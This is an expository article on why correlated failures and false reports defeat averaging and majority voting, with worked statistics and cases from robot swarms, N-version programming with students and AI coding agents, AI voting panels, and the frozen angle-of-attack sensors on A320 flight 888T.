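# How correlated failures and false reports defeat collective systems that rely on averaging

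## How averaging protects a group, and what it assumes

A collective system pools reports from many members and acts on the result. The members may be robots in a swarm, sensors in an array, AI models that vote on an answer, or computers that train one model together. A rule such as a mean, a median or a majority vote combines their reports into a single value or choice, called the aggregate. Pooling works because mistakes with unrelated causes tend to cancel, so many mediocre instruments together can be as accurate as one good one. It can fail when members' mistakes share a cause and add up instead of canceling, which is called a correlated failure. It can also fail when a member sends a false report, which is one that does not reflect what the member observed or computed, whether or not anyone intends deceit.

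Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, simulated twenty robots estimating what fraction of a floor's tiles is white. The floor is a square, 2 metres on a side, with 400 black and white tiles, and the true fraction is 0.75. Each robot wanders over the floor and checks the colour beneath it once a second. After 45 seconds, it takes the fraction of its sightings that were white as its reading. A real swarm might estimate the average radiation over a contaminated site in much the same way. Each robot can communicate only with robots less than 50 cm away. It also sees only a small part of the floor, so one robot that crosses a dark patch may read 0.60 while another reads 0.90.

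### What a mean does to errors

Write robot i's reading as xᵢ = θ + eᵢ, where θ is the true fraction and eᵢ is the robot's error. Suppose that the errors average zero over many trials and that each has variance σ², the average squared error. The mean of n readings equals θ plus the mean of the errors, and its variance is

Var(mean) = (1/n²) × (the n variances + the covariances of all pairs).

A covariance measures whether two errors tend to rise and fall together. If the robots' errors are independent, every covariance is zero, and the variance of the mean is nσ²/n², or σ²/n. *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, by Xiao, Boyd and Lall, gives the same result for a network of sensors. It also shows that when the noise follows a bell curve, the plain mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed readings most probable.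 So when sensors are equally accurate and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

For the tile floor, σ would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 45), or about 0.065, if a robot's 45 sightings were independent. They are not quite independent, since a robot can spend several seconds on the same tile. A more cautious figure is σ = 0.10, which is what about 19 independent sightings would give. A single reading then falls between 0.55 and 0.95 about 19 times in 20. The mean of 20 readings has variance 0.01/20 = 0.0005 and standard deviation 0.0224, so it usually falls between 0.71 and 0.79. Halving the standard deviation would take 80 robots. Losing one of the 20 robots would raise it only to 0.0229.

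An experiment with physical robots supports this. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo ran the task with 24 robots on a floor that was 25% white. When every robot worked properly, the swarm's estimate missed the true value by a median of 0.6 percentage points, and a plain average of sensor values, computed offline for comparison, missed it by 0.5. The error is smaller than for a single round because each robot contributed many readings over a run.

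### The same protection for votes

Suppose the robots only had to decide, by majority vote, whether white tiles outnumber black ones. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this kind of vote in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern statement: if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability p above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1.

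If p = 0.6, the probability that all three voters in a group of three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This rises to 0.826 for 21 voters and about 0.98 for 101, because the share of correct votes settles near 0.6, above one half, as the group grows. If p = 0.4, a majority of 21 is right with probability only 0.174, and adding voters lowers that probability further.

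### Three assumptions

Independence is the assumption that people most often accept too readily. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, voters who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still make correlated errors. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same overheated room. Similarly, twenty robots that never exchange messages can share a sensor design and a badly lit floor. The covariances between their errors are then no longer zero, and adding members cannot reduce the variance of the mean below a certain level. Redundant machines that fail on the same input and AI models that make the same mistakes also violate independence.

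Averaging also assumes that the errors centre on the truth. If every robot's sensor mistakes scuffed black tiles for white and so overstates the white fraction by b, the mean squared error of the average is σ²/n + b², and only the first term shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.05, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is 0.055 for 20 robots and 0.050 for 2,000. In a vote, the equivalent is a p below one half. Correlated failures also break this assumption when their shared cause pushes the errors in the same direction every time. A shared error counts as correlation if it changes between occasions and as bias if it stays constant, but on any single occasion the group is equally wrong in either case.

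Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that these two assumptions are in tension. Voters' errors may well be independent if we consider only cases that share the same circumstances, such as the same witness and the same lighting. But some circumstances are misleading, and in them the typical voter is more often wrong than right. Suppose that each voter is right with probability 0.7 on four tasks in five, and with probability 0.2 on the fifth, which is misleading. Averaged over all tasks, each voter is still right 60% of the time, as before. Yet a majority of 21 is now right with probability 0.78, down from 0.83, and this probability never exceeds 0.80 however large the group, because a large group gets nearly every misleading task wrong. Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group is almost certain to be right therefore no longer holds, though it is often still true that larger groups tend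 to do better.

The last assumption is that every robot honestly reports what it measured. The derivation used xᵢ both for robot i's measurement and for the value it sent to the others, but the two can differ. Strobel and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as most swarm protocols do, that every robot works as expected, because dust can block a sensor and an intruder can take control of a robot. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine agent for a member that departs from its intended behaviour in any way, through fault or malice, and that may tell different members different things. Lying robots break the assumption of honest reporting, as do attackers who forge extra identities, participants who send false updates to a jointly trained model, and language-model agents that pass on false messages. Such reports usually violate the other two assumptions as well, since a liar's errors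 need not centre on zero and several liars can agree on what to say.

### Averaging without a centre

A swarm has no central computer to collect 20 readings and divide by 20. It can still find the average by local exchange, using what control theorists call a linear consensus protocol: each member repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2003), in *Consensus Protocols for Networks of Dynamic Agents*, gave an early analysis of such protocols. In symbols,

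xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where j runs over the neighbours of i and the weights on the right add up to 1.

The weights determine the value a group agrees on. Suppose three robots in a line, A–B–C, have readings of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.75, which average 0.75. If each robot repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours', weighting them all equally, the three converge on 0.771, because B has two neighbours and its high reading therefore counts for more. *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, by Xiao, Boyd and Lall, proposes a rule that avoids this. Two linked members give each other the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their neighbour counts, and each keeps the remaining weight for itself. Here both links get 1/3. After one exchange the values are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and after three they are 0.728, 0.750 and 0.772. The total never changes,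 because whatever one robot gains another loses, so the three can only converge on the true average.

Members don't need to know the size of the group or the layout of the network, and the links between them don't have to be reliable. Xiao and colleagues prove that the values converge to the average even if many links fail permanently, as long as the links that keep recurring would connect every member if combined. This protects the group well against missing messages but not against wrong ones.

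The tile-counting robots use a variant with equal weights. At the end of each 45-second phase, a robot averages its own fresh reading with the latest estimates of the robots in range (2.4 on average). A robot that has just read 0.80 and hears 0.70 and 0.78 from two neighbours moves to 0.76. Because fresh readings keep coming in, the estimates never become identical, so Strobel and colleagues count the swarm as having reached consensus when its highest and lowest estimates differ by less than 0.02. They tested floors from 0% to 100% white in steps of ten, with 40 runs of 1,000 seconds at each step. With no faulty robots, the estimate of one robot picked at random was off by less than 0.08 on average. That bound is looser than the 0.022 calculated above for an ideal mean, as expected when each robot hears from only a few others and gives its own latest noisy reading a weight of about a third.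 However, a single stubborn agent, which keeps repeating the same value and never updates, is enough to draw every other member to that value.

### The belief in safety in numbers

Swarm robotics, the study of how many simple robots can produce useful collective behaviour through local interaction, developed around the idea that such groups are inherently robust. Şahin's *Swarm Robotics* (2005) drew this idea from social insects and gave four reasons for it: one robot can replace another, coordination doesn't depend on any single part of the swarm, simple robots have less to break, and many sensors together raise the signal-to-noise ratio. The last reason refers to the same effect as σ²/n, the reduction in variance from averaging. Strobel and colleagues call it an "original and pivotal assumption" of the field that numbers and decentralisation are enough to protect a swarm against both malfunction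 and malice.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, were among the first to check whether redundancy protects a robot swarm. The textbook formula for redundancy is R = 1 − pᴺ, where each of N robots fails independently with probability p and the system is lost only when all of them fail. With p = 0.1 and 20 robots, the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰. But the formula assumes that one surviving robot can do the whole job, which is usually not true in a swarm. It also treats every robot as either working or dead, which leaves out partial failures.

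The test case was a swarm that has to travel to a beacon and surround it. The robots stay together by radio, and one that loses touch with too many of its neighbours turns back. Winfield and Nembrini traced the effects of six kinds of fault, each in a small number of robots, on five collective behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor one and six were serious. Total breakdown, the worst fault for a single robot, did the swarm the least harm, because a dead robot drops off the radio network and becomes one more obstacle to steer around. The serious cases all came from robots that could no longer travel but stayed in radio contact. Such a robot anchors the swarm because the others still treat it as a member and stay near it.

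When Winfield and Nembrini added this fault to the reliability formula, adding robots beyond a small number made the swarm less reliable. If each robot has a 0.1 chance of dying and a 0.001 chance of becoming an anchor, and a single anchor is enough to stop the swarm, the most reliable size is between three and four robots. Reliability is 0.996 with three robots and 0.980 with 20. Winfield and Nembrini reasonably added a caveat to this result, since in their simulations a swarm could sometimes drag itself free. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

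In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten real robots towards an infrared beacon, disabled one or two on the way and timed how long the rest took to get clear, with ten runs for each condition. The swarm would have taken 328 seconds on average to leave behind a robot that caused no delay. It took 387 seconds to get clear of one completely dead robot, and 879 to get clear of one whose motors had failed but which was still signalling. With two robots of the second kind, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The times varied a good deal between runs, but not enough to explain the gap between the two kinds of failure. Larger swarms suffer more breakdowns and also take longer to get clear of each one, so their model predicts that reliability falls with size, reaching 0.5 for 40 robots if each robot fails once in eight hours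 on average. That figure is less trustworthy than the predicted decline, because it extrapolates from trials with ten robots and assumes that every failure is of the worst kind.

The faults in these trials affected movement, but the same asymmetry holds for reports. A robot that goes silent barely reduces the accuracy of the average, but one with a broken sensor and a working radio keeps sending faulty readings, which count as much as the other robots' readings.

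A further difficulty, which neither study set out to examine, is that robots can fail for a shared reason. The term pᴺ multiplies the robots' failure probabilities together, which is valid only if they fail independently. Winfield and Nembrini analysed only random, independent faults and left out design errors. But Şahin's criteria for a swarm call for large groups of identical robots, so a design error in one robot is present in all of them.

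## Why correlated errors do not average out

Suppose the twenty tile-counting robots share one type of light sensor, which reads high in bright light and low in dim light, and the lighting changes from one trial to the next. In a bright trial, every robot misreads some scuffed black tiles as white, so all twenty readings are too high. The errors still average zero over many trials, but they are no longer independent, so σ²/n no longer gives the variance of their mean.

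### The variance of a correlated mean

Let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ, so that each covariance is ρσ². The sum behind the variance of the mean contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Therefore

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The variance of the average can also be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ². If correlations differ between pairs, the formula still holds with their average in place of ρ.

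The effective group size is the number of independent members whose mean would have this same variance. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. By this formula, the panel of AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth about two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

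With ρ at only 0.1, 20 members count as 20/2.9, or about 6.9, independent members. A thousand members count as about 9.9, and no number of members counts as more than 10. On the tile floor, where σ = 0.10, the mean of 20 readings has a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.022 if the errors were independent. Adding another 980 robots would lower it only to 0.032, whereas a thousand robots with independent errors would reach 0.003.

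### A fixed bias and a shared shock

Now add the fixed bias b from the previous section to the robots' errors, and let S, the shared shock, stand for the part that changes with the lighting but hits every robot equally. Each error is then

eᵢ = b + S + uᵢ,

where uᵢ is independent noise, S averages zero with variance ρσ², and uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Any two errors then have correlation ρ, and the mean squared error of the average is

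b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the same result in the form b² + σ²/n_eff. With b = 0.05 and the values above, the typical error is 0.063 for 20 robots and 0.059 for an unlimited number.

Adding robots reduces neither the bias b nor the shock's variance, but other measures can. The operator could measure b in trials on a floor of known colour and then subtract it. This correction wouldn't remove the shock, which changes from day to day. Repeating the measurement on T days with unrelated lighting would cut the shock's variance to ρσ²/T, but it wouldn't reduce the bias.

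A language model's typical error on one estimation question stays the same however often one asks it, so for that question the error is a bias. Across many questions, this error varies from one question to the next and shows up as correlation between the model's repeated answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, such question-by-question errors made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging many answers reduced the error by only about 6%.

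### Why close agreement misleads

An engineer who doesn't know the true white fraction may judge the precision of the average from how closely the robots agree. The difference between two readings is

xᵢ − xⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ,

because b and S cancel. The spread among members therefore contains no trace of the shared error. On average the sample variance comes to (1 − ρ)σ², and the usual formula for the standard error of a mean divides that by n.

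For 20 robots with ρ = 0.1, this calculation gives a standard error of about 0.021, but the true value is 0.038. For a thousand robots it gives 0.003 when the true value is 0.032, so the engineer underestimates the error by a factor of ten. Stronger correlation lowers the calculated standard error and raises the true one. At ρ = 0.9, the readings cluster three times more tightly than independent ones would, so the calculation gives 0.007 for 20 robots. The true value is 0.095, hardly better than a single robot's.

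### Votes that share one factor

A vote is either right or wrong, so a shared shock can't simply be added to it. The usual device is a hidden score that a cut-off turns into a vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a version that credit analysts know as the Vasicek model. Each member i gets the score

Zᵢ = √ρ_L W + √(1 − ρ_L) εᵢ.

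W is a factor common to all members, such as how misleading the case is, and εᵢ is private to member i. W and the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score therefore also has variance 1, and any two scores have correlation ρ_L, the latent correlation.

Member i votes correctly if Zᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. This cut-off makes each member right with probability p. For p = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.84.

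Now fix the case, and with it the value w of the common factor. Only the private parts still vary, so the votes are independent, and each is right with probability

q(w) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ_L w) / √(1 − ρ_L)).

In a very large group the share of correct votes settles at q(w). With p = 0.8 and ρ_L = 0.6, that share is 91% on a typical case (w = 0), 54% on a fairly misleading one (w = 1) and 13% on a very misleading one (w = 2). The majority is wrong whenever q(w) is below one half, which happens when w exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ_L. The probability of that is the error limit for a large group:

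Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ_L).

For p = 0.8 and ρ_L = 0.6, this error rate is Φ(−0.84/0.77) = Φ(−1.09), or about 14%. A single member is wrong 20% of the time, so even an infinite committee removes less than a third of the error. Most of that reduction comes from the first 21 members, since a majority of three errs 17% of the time and a majority of 21 errs 14.4%. If the votes were independent, a majority of 21 would err about once in a thousand cases.

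The latent correlation is larger than the correlation between the votes, because applying a cut-off to the scores discards part of what they share. For members who are right 80% of the time, the two correlations compare as follows.

| Latent correlation ρ_L | Correlation of the votes | Error of an infinite majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 14% |
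| 0.9 | 0.69 | 19% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that even the best possible decision rule has the same limit as a plain majority vote, provided that members are equally accurate, equally correlated and no more error-prone on true statements than on false ones. When members differ, a rule that accounts for which members tend to err together may do better.

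Correlated errors also make a large majority weaker evidence that its answer is right. If votes are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). For p = 0.8 and a split of 90 to 10, the odds that the majority is right are 4⁸⁰ to 1. In the one-factor model with the same p and ρ_L = 0.6, a 90% majority in a very large group is right with probability of only about 0.91, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. According to Li and Hai, near-unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence for a proposal than a moderate majority if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

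### How much correlation a jury can bear

Jury theorists spent decades relaxing Condorcet's assumption of independent votes before anyone polled language models. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reviews this work, including Boland's 1989 model, in which an opinion leader or an outside influence, such as the quality of the court evidence, sways the voters. In a simple version, the leader is right with probability p. Every other voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, with the same probability p of being right. The votes of any two followers then have correlation π².

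Suppose p = 0.8 and the leader is wrong. In a large jury, the share of correct votes is (1 − π) × 0.8, which is above one half when π is below 0.375. Below that threshold, the independent voters outvote those who follow the leader, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Above it, a large jury sides with the leader even when the leader is wrong, so ten thousand voters are right 80% of the time, the same as a single voter. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a general condition, π < Δp/(1 + Δp), which yields the same 0.375 if Δp is the difference between the chances of a right and a wrong vote, here 0.8 − 0.2.

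At the threshold, the correlation between two votes is only 0.14. Slightly below the threshold, the effective group size is capped at about seven, yet the majority of a large jury is almost always right. This is because the cap limits the precision of an average, whereas a majority verdict only requires more than half the votes to be correct, so a shared shock too small to bring the correct votes below half does not change the verdict.

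Accuracy and pairwise correlation are therefore not enough to predict how often a majority will be right. Kaniovski explains that three voters can produce eight patterns of right and wrong votes. The probabilities of these patterns must add up to 1 and match three accuracies and three correlations, which gives seven equations for eight unknowns. If each voter is right with probability 0.6 and each pair has correlation 0.2, the majority can be right with any probability from 0.41 to 0.79, compared with 0.65 for independent votes. The majority is right most often when either all three voters are wrong or at least two are right, because few correct votes are then wasted. It is right least often when correct votes bunch together, so that either all three voters are right or, usually, only one is right and is outvoted.

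Ladha looked for a guarantee that needs pairwise correlations only. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem of 1992, the majority is right with probability at least

d² / (V + d²),

where d is the expected number of correct votes in excess of n/2 and V is the variance of the number of correct votes. For a large jury with equal correlations this becomes (p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + ρp(1 − p)). With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.01, the majority is right at least 98% of the time. With ρ = 0.37 the guarantee drops to 60%, although the one-factor model gives 86% for the same correlation. The bound is loose because it must cover every pattern of votes with those correlations, including very unfavourable ones. In a second paper, of 1993, Ladha assumed that votes are independent once the shared information is fixed, as in the one-factor model. *Majority Correctness in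 Social Networks* (2026) summarises the result: a majority still beats a single voter under broad conditions, by a margin that shrinks as correlation rises.

### When a small group does better than a large one

In the one-factor model, extra members may not help, but they do no harm. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) describes conditions under which extra members do harm. It models animals that choose between two options, such as two feeding sites, by majority vote, using two cues. Each animal samples the first cue independently, such as a faint local smell, and each sample is right with probability r. The second cue is shared, such as a landmark that looks the same to every animal, and is right with probability s. Each animal relies on the independent cue with probability u and on the shared cue otherwise.

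In a very large group, a fraction ur of the animals follow the independent cue and are right. If ur exceeds one half (u > 1/(2r)), these animals form a majority and the group's accuracy approaches 1. Otherwise, the group is right only when the shared cue is right, so its accuracy approaches s, even if most of the animals ignore the shared cue. Boland's model has the same condition, with a leader in place of the shared cue, but here the cue may be less reliable than the animals.

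Suppose that r = 0.7, u = 0.6 and s = 0.5, so the shared cue is no better than a coin toss. The group would need u above 0.71 to become reliable as it grows. An animal votes correctly with probability 0.82 when the shared cue happens to be right and 0.42 when it is wrong, which leads to these accuracies for the majority:

| Group size | Shared cue right | Shared cue wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
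| 1 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Increasing the group from one animal to five raises accuracy by 14 points when the shared cue is right and lowers it by 7 when the cue is wrong. Beyond five, adding animals can raise accuracy only a little when the cue is right but can lower it a lot when the cue is wrong. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five, and a group of 21 does slightly worse than a lone animal. Kao and Couzin attribute the small group's advantage to noise. In a group of five, three animals will quite often happen to use the independent cue and be right, so they can override a misleading shared cue. In a group of 101, the proportion of such animals stays too close to its average for that to happen often.

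The votes in this example have a pairwise correlation of about 0.17. When votes are independent within each occasion, their correlation is the variance of the members' accuracy across occasions divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average accuracy. The voters in the previous section, who were right with probability 0.7 on most tasks and 0.2 on misleading ones, have the same correlation and nearly the same average accuracy. But in a large group, the majority of those voters is right 80% of the time, while the majority of these animals is right only 50% of the time.

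How often small groups do better than large ones depends on how animals use the cues. Kao and Couzin varied the reliability of both cues between 0.5 and 1 and measured the share of combinations in which accuracy keeps rising towards 1 as groups grow. The share was 50% if animals always use the more reliable cue, 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and zero if they pick a cue at random. These figures count every combination equally, so they do not estimate how common such environments are in nature. The peak in accuracy is also less general than the paper's title may suggest. In a second model, each animal separately samples a single cue, but a water current raises or lowers the cue's reliability for all of them at once. Large groups become reliable in only a third of the cases, and in the rest the best group usually has one member or unlimited members, seldom a moderate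 number.

Both models also assume that the animals simply count first opinions. *The wisdom of stalemates*, which uses the same two cues, finds that a group that exchanges opinions until it reaches consensus is substantially more accurate than one that takes a simple majority vote. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that dividing a large group into subgroups can also help, because the group then decides as a smaller one would.

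### When correlation does little harm

Correlation does fairly little harm when it is local. If each robot's error has correlation 0.5 with those of its four nearest neighbours and none with the rest, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + 4 × 0.5)/n, or 3σ²/n. Averaging a thousand such robots is then about as accurate as averaging 333 independent ones, compared with 9.9 when every pair has correlation 0.1. More generally, Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that with a suitable voting rule, a large group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

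Negatively correlated errors average out better than independent ones. If bright light made half of the robots read high and the other half read low by the same amount, the light's effect would cancel in the mean. Negative correlation has a limit, because twenty errors can't all be opposites of one another. For n members, the correlation shared by every pair cannot lie below −1/(n − 1), about −0.05 for 20, and at that value the variance of the mean is zero. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example for votes, in which exactly 11 of 21 voters are right on every occasion and chance decides which 11. Each voter is right only 52% of the time, but the majority is always right. With 21 independent voters of the same accuracy, the majority would be right about 59% of the time. Groups rarely get such an arrangement by accident, since a shared design or shared surroundings usually push members'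 errors in the same direction.

With more than two possible answers, it also matters whether members who are wrong together give the same wrong answer. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with each member right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each member right 30% of the time. The members' successes then have correlation 0.375. With two options, a majority vote in a large group would get the hard questions wrong. But if the wrong answers to a hard question are spread evenly over seven wrong options, each gets only 10% of the votes and the correct answer wins with 30%, so scattered mistakes do little damage. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, when members answer independently once the question is fixed, the most popular answer in a large group is the one that a single member is most likely to give. If a shared misconception draws 40% of the members to one wrong answer, that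 answer beats the correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call this "confabulation consensus" when it occurs among language models.

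## Correlated failures measured in redundant machines and AI models

Running three copies of one program protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because all three copies fail on the same input. N-version programming is meant to prevent such shared failures. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, the voter will lack a correct majority on only about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²). By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signals around Gothenburg.

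### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

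Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count is about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

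Programs written at different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or campus does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared in programs from both universities.

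The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can compute the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the task required. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

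### The dispute that followed

The result drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length. The critics argued that students working alone on a short program, without a prescribed development method, had not done N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

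Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares the programs' outputs, not their faults. Two quite different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened repeatedly in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so counting identical faults cannot show that failures are independent. The Los Angeles study did not test independence statistically. A NASA team that included one of the critics tested 20 versions and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

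Critics also objected to the definition of failure. If two of three versions fail in different ways, no wrong answer gets a majority, so the critics did not count this as a system failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it delivers no result when it is supposed to. The better definition depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red when two programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight often needs an answer.

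Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about whether the programs failed independently. It is less clear how far a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because neither side had run a controlled comparison. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably make little difference. Butler and Finelli, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raised the more basic problem that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. The usual limit for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, and even a million tests are far too few to show that a system meets it.

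Voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never claimed it was useless. A single version failed 702 times per million inputs on average. The published counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times per million. That rate is 19 times lower than a single version's, but more than 30 times higher than it would be if the versions failed independently.

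### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model to write one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

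| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million inputs, single version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures per million inputs, majority of three | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1.1 | about 0.3 |

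The AI-written programs were individually more reliable, but voting helped them less. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 versions that failed at all, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs combined programs from different languages and tools. The matching failures usually occurred because, to decide whether three points fit inside a circle, the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. A majority vote among three programs cannot correct a fault like this when two of them share it.

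Ron and colleagues consider their result strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, since voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds. However, more than half of the single-version average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two sound programs would outvote. Without that program, the single-version average would be about 173, not much above the 131 for trios. In this experiment, voting mainly protected against an unusually bad program and did much less against faults that many programs shared. Both experiments used the same missile problem, so they do not show how strongly failures correlate in other kinds of software.

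### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

Redundant hardware usually consists of identical parts in the same surroundings, so failures are even more likely to coincide. An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In normal operation, the flight computers use the readings to keep the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

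On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T took off from Perpignan, France, to check an A320's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, gives the official account in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. While the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 became stuck and stayed that way for the rest of the flight. The crew later tested the automatic stall protection, lost control and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

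According to the findings of the bureau's final report, which the aviation site Code7700 reproduces, the blockage began three days before the flight, when workers rinsed dust off the aircraft with fresh water without first covering the sensors, a step the cleaning procedure required. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at altitude. The sensors jammed within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These values were close because both sensors had been measuring the same steady cruise when they froze. Their shared surroundings therefore determined both when they failed and what false values they reported.

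Investigators inferred that sensor 3 still worked because the stall warning sounded at about the right angle, even though the other two sensors were stuck at a cruising value. A monitor that compares three readings normally treats the two that agree as sound and the third as faulty. This protects against one broken sensor, but if two break in the same way, the monitor rejects the correct reading. The findings fit that pattern, since the monitoring system did not warn the crew of the blockage, and the stall protection no longer worked although one sensor was still measuring correctly.

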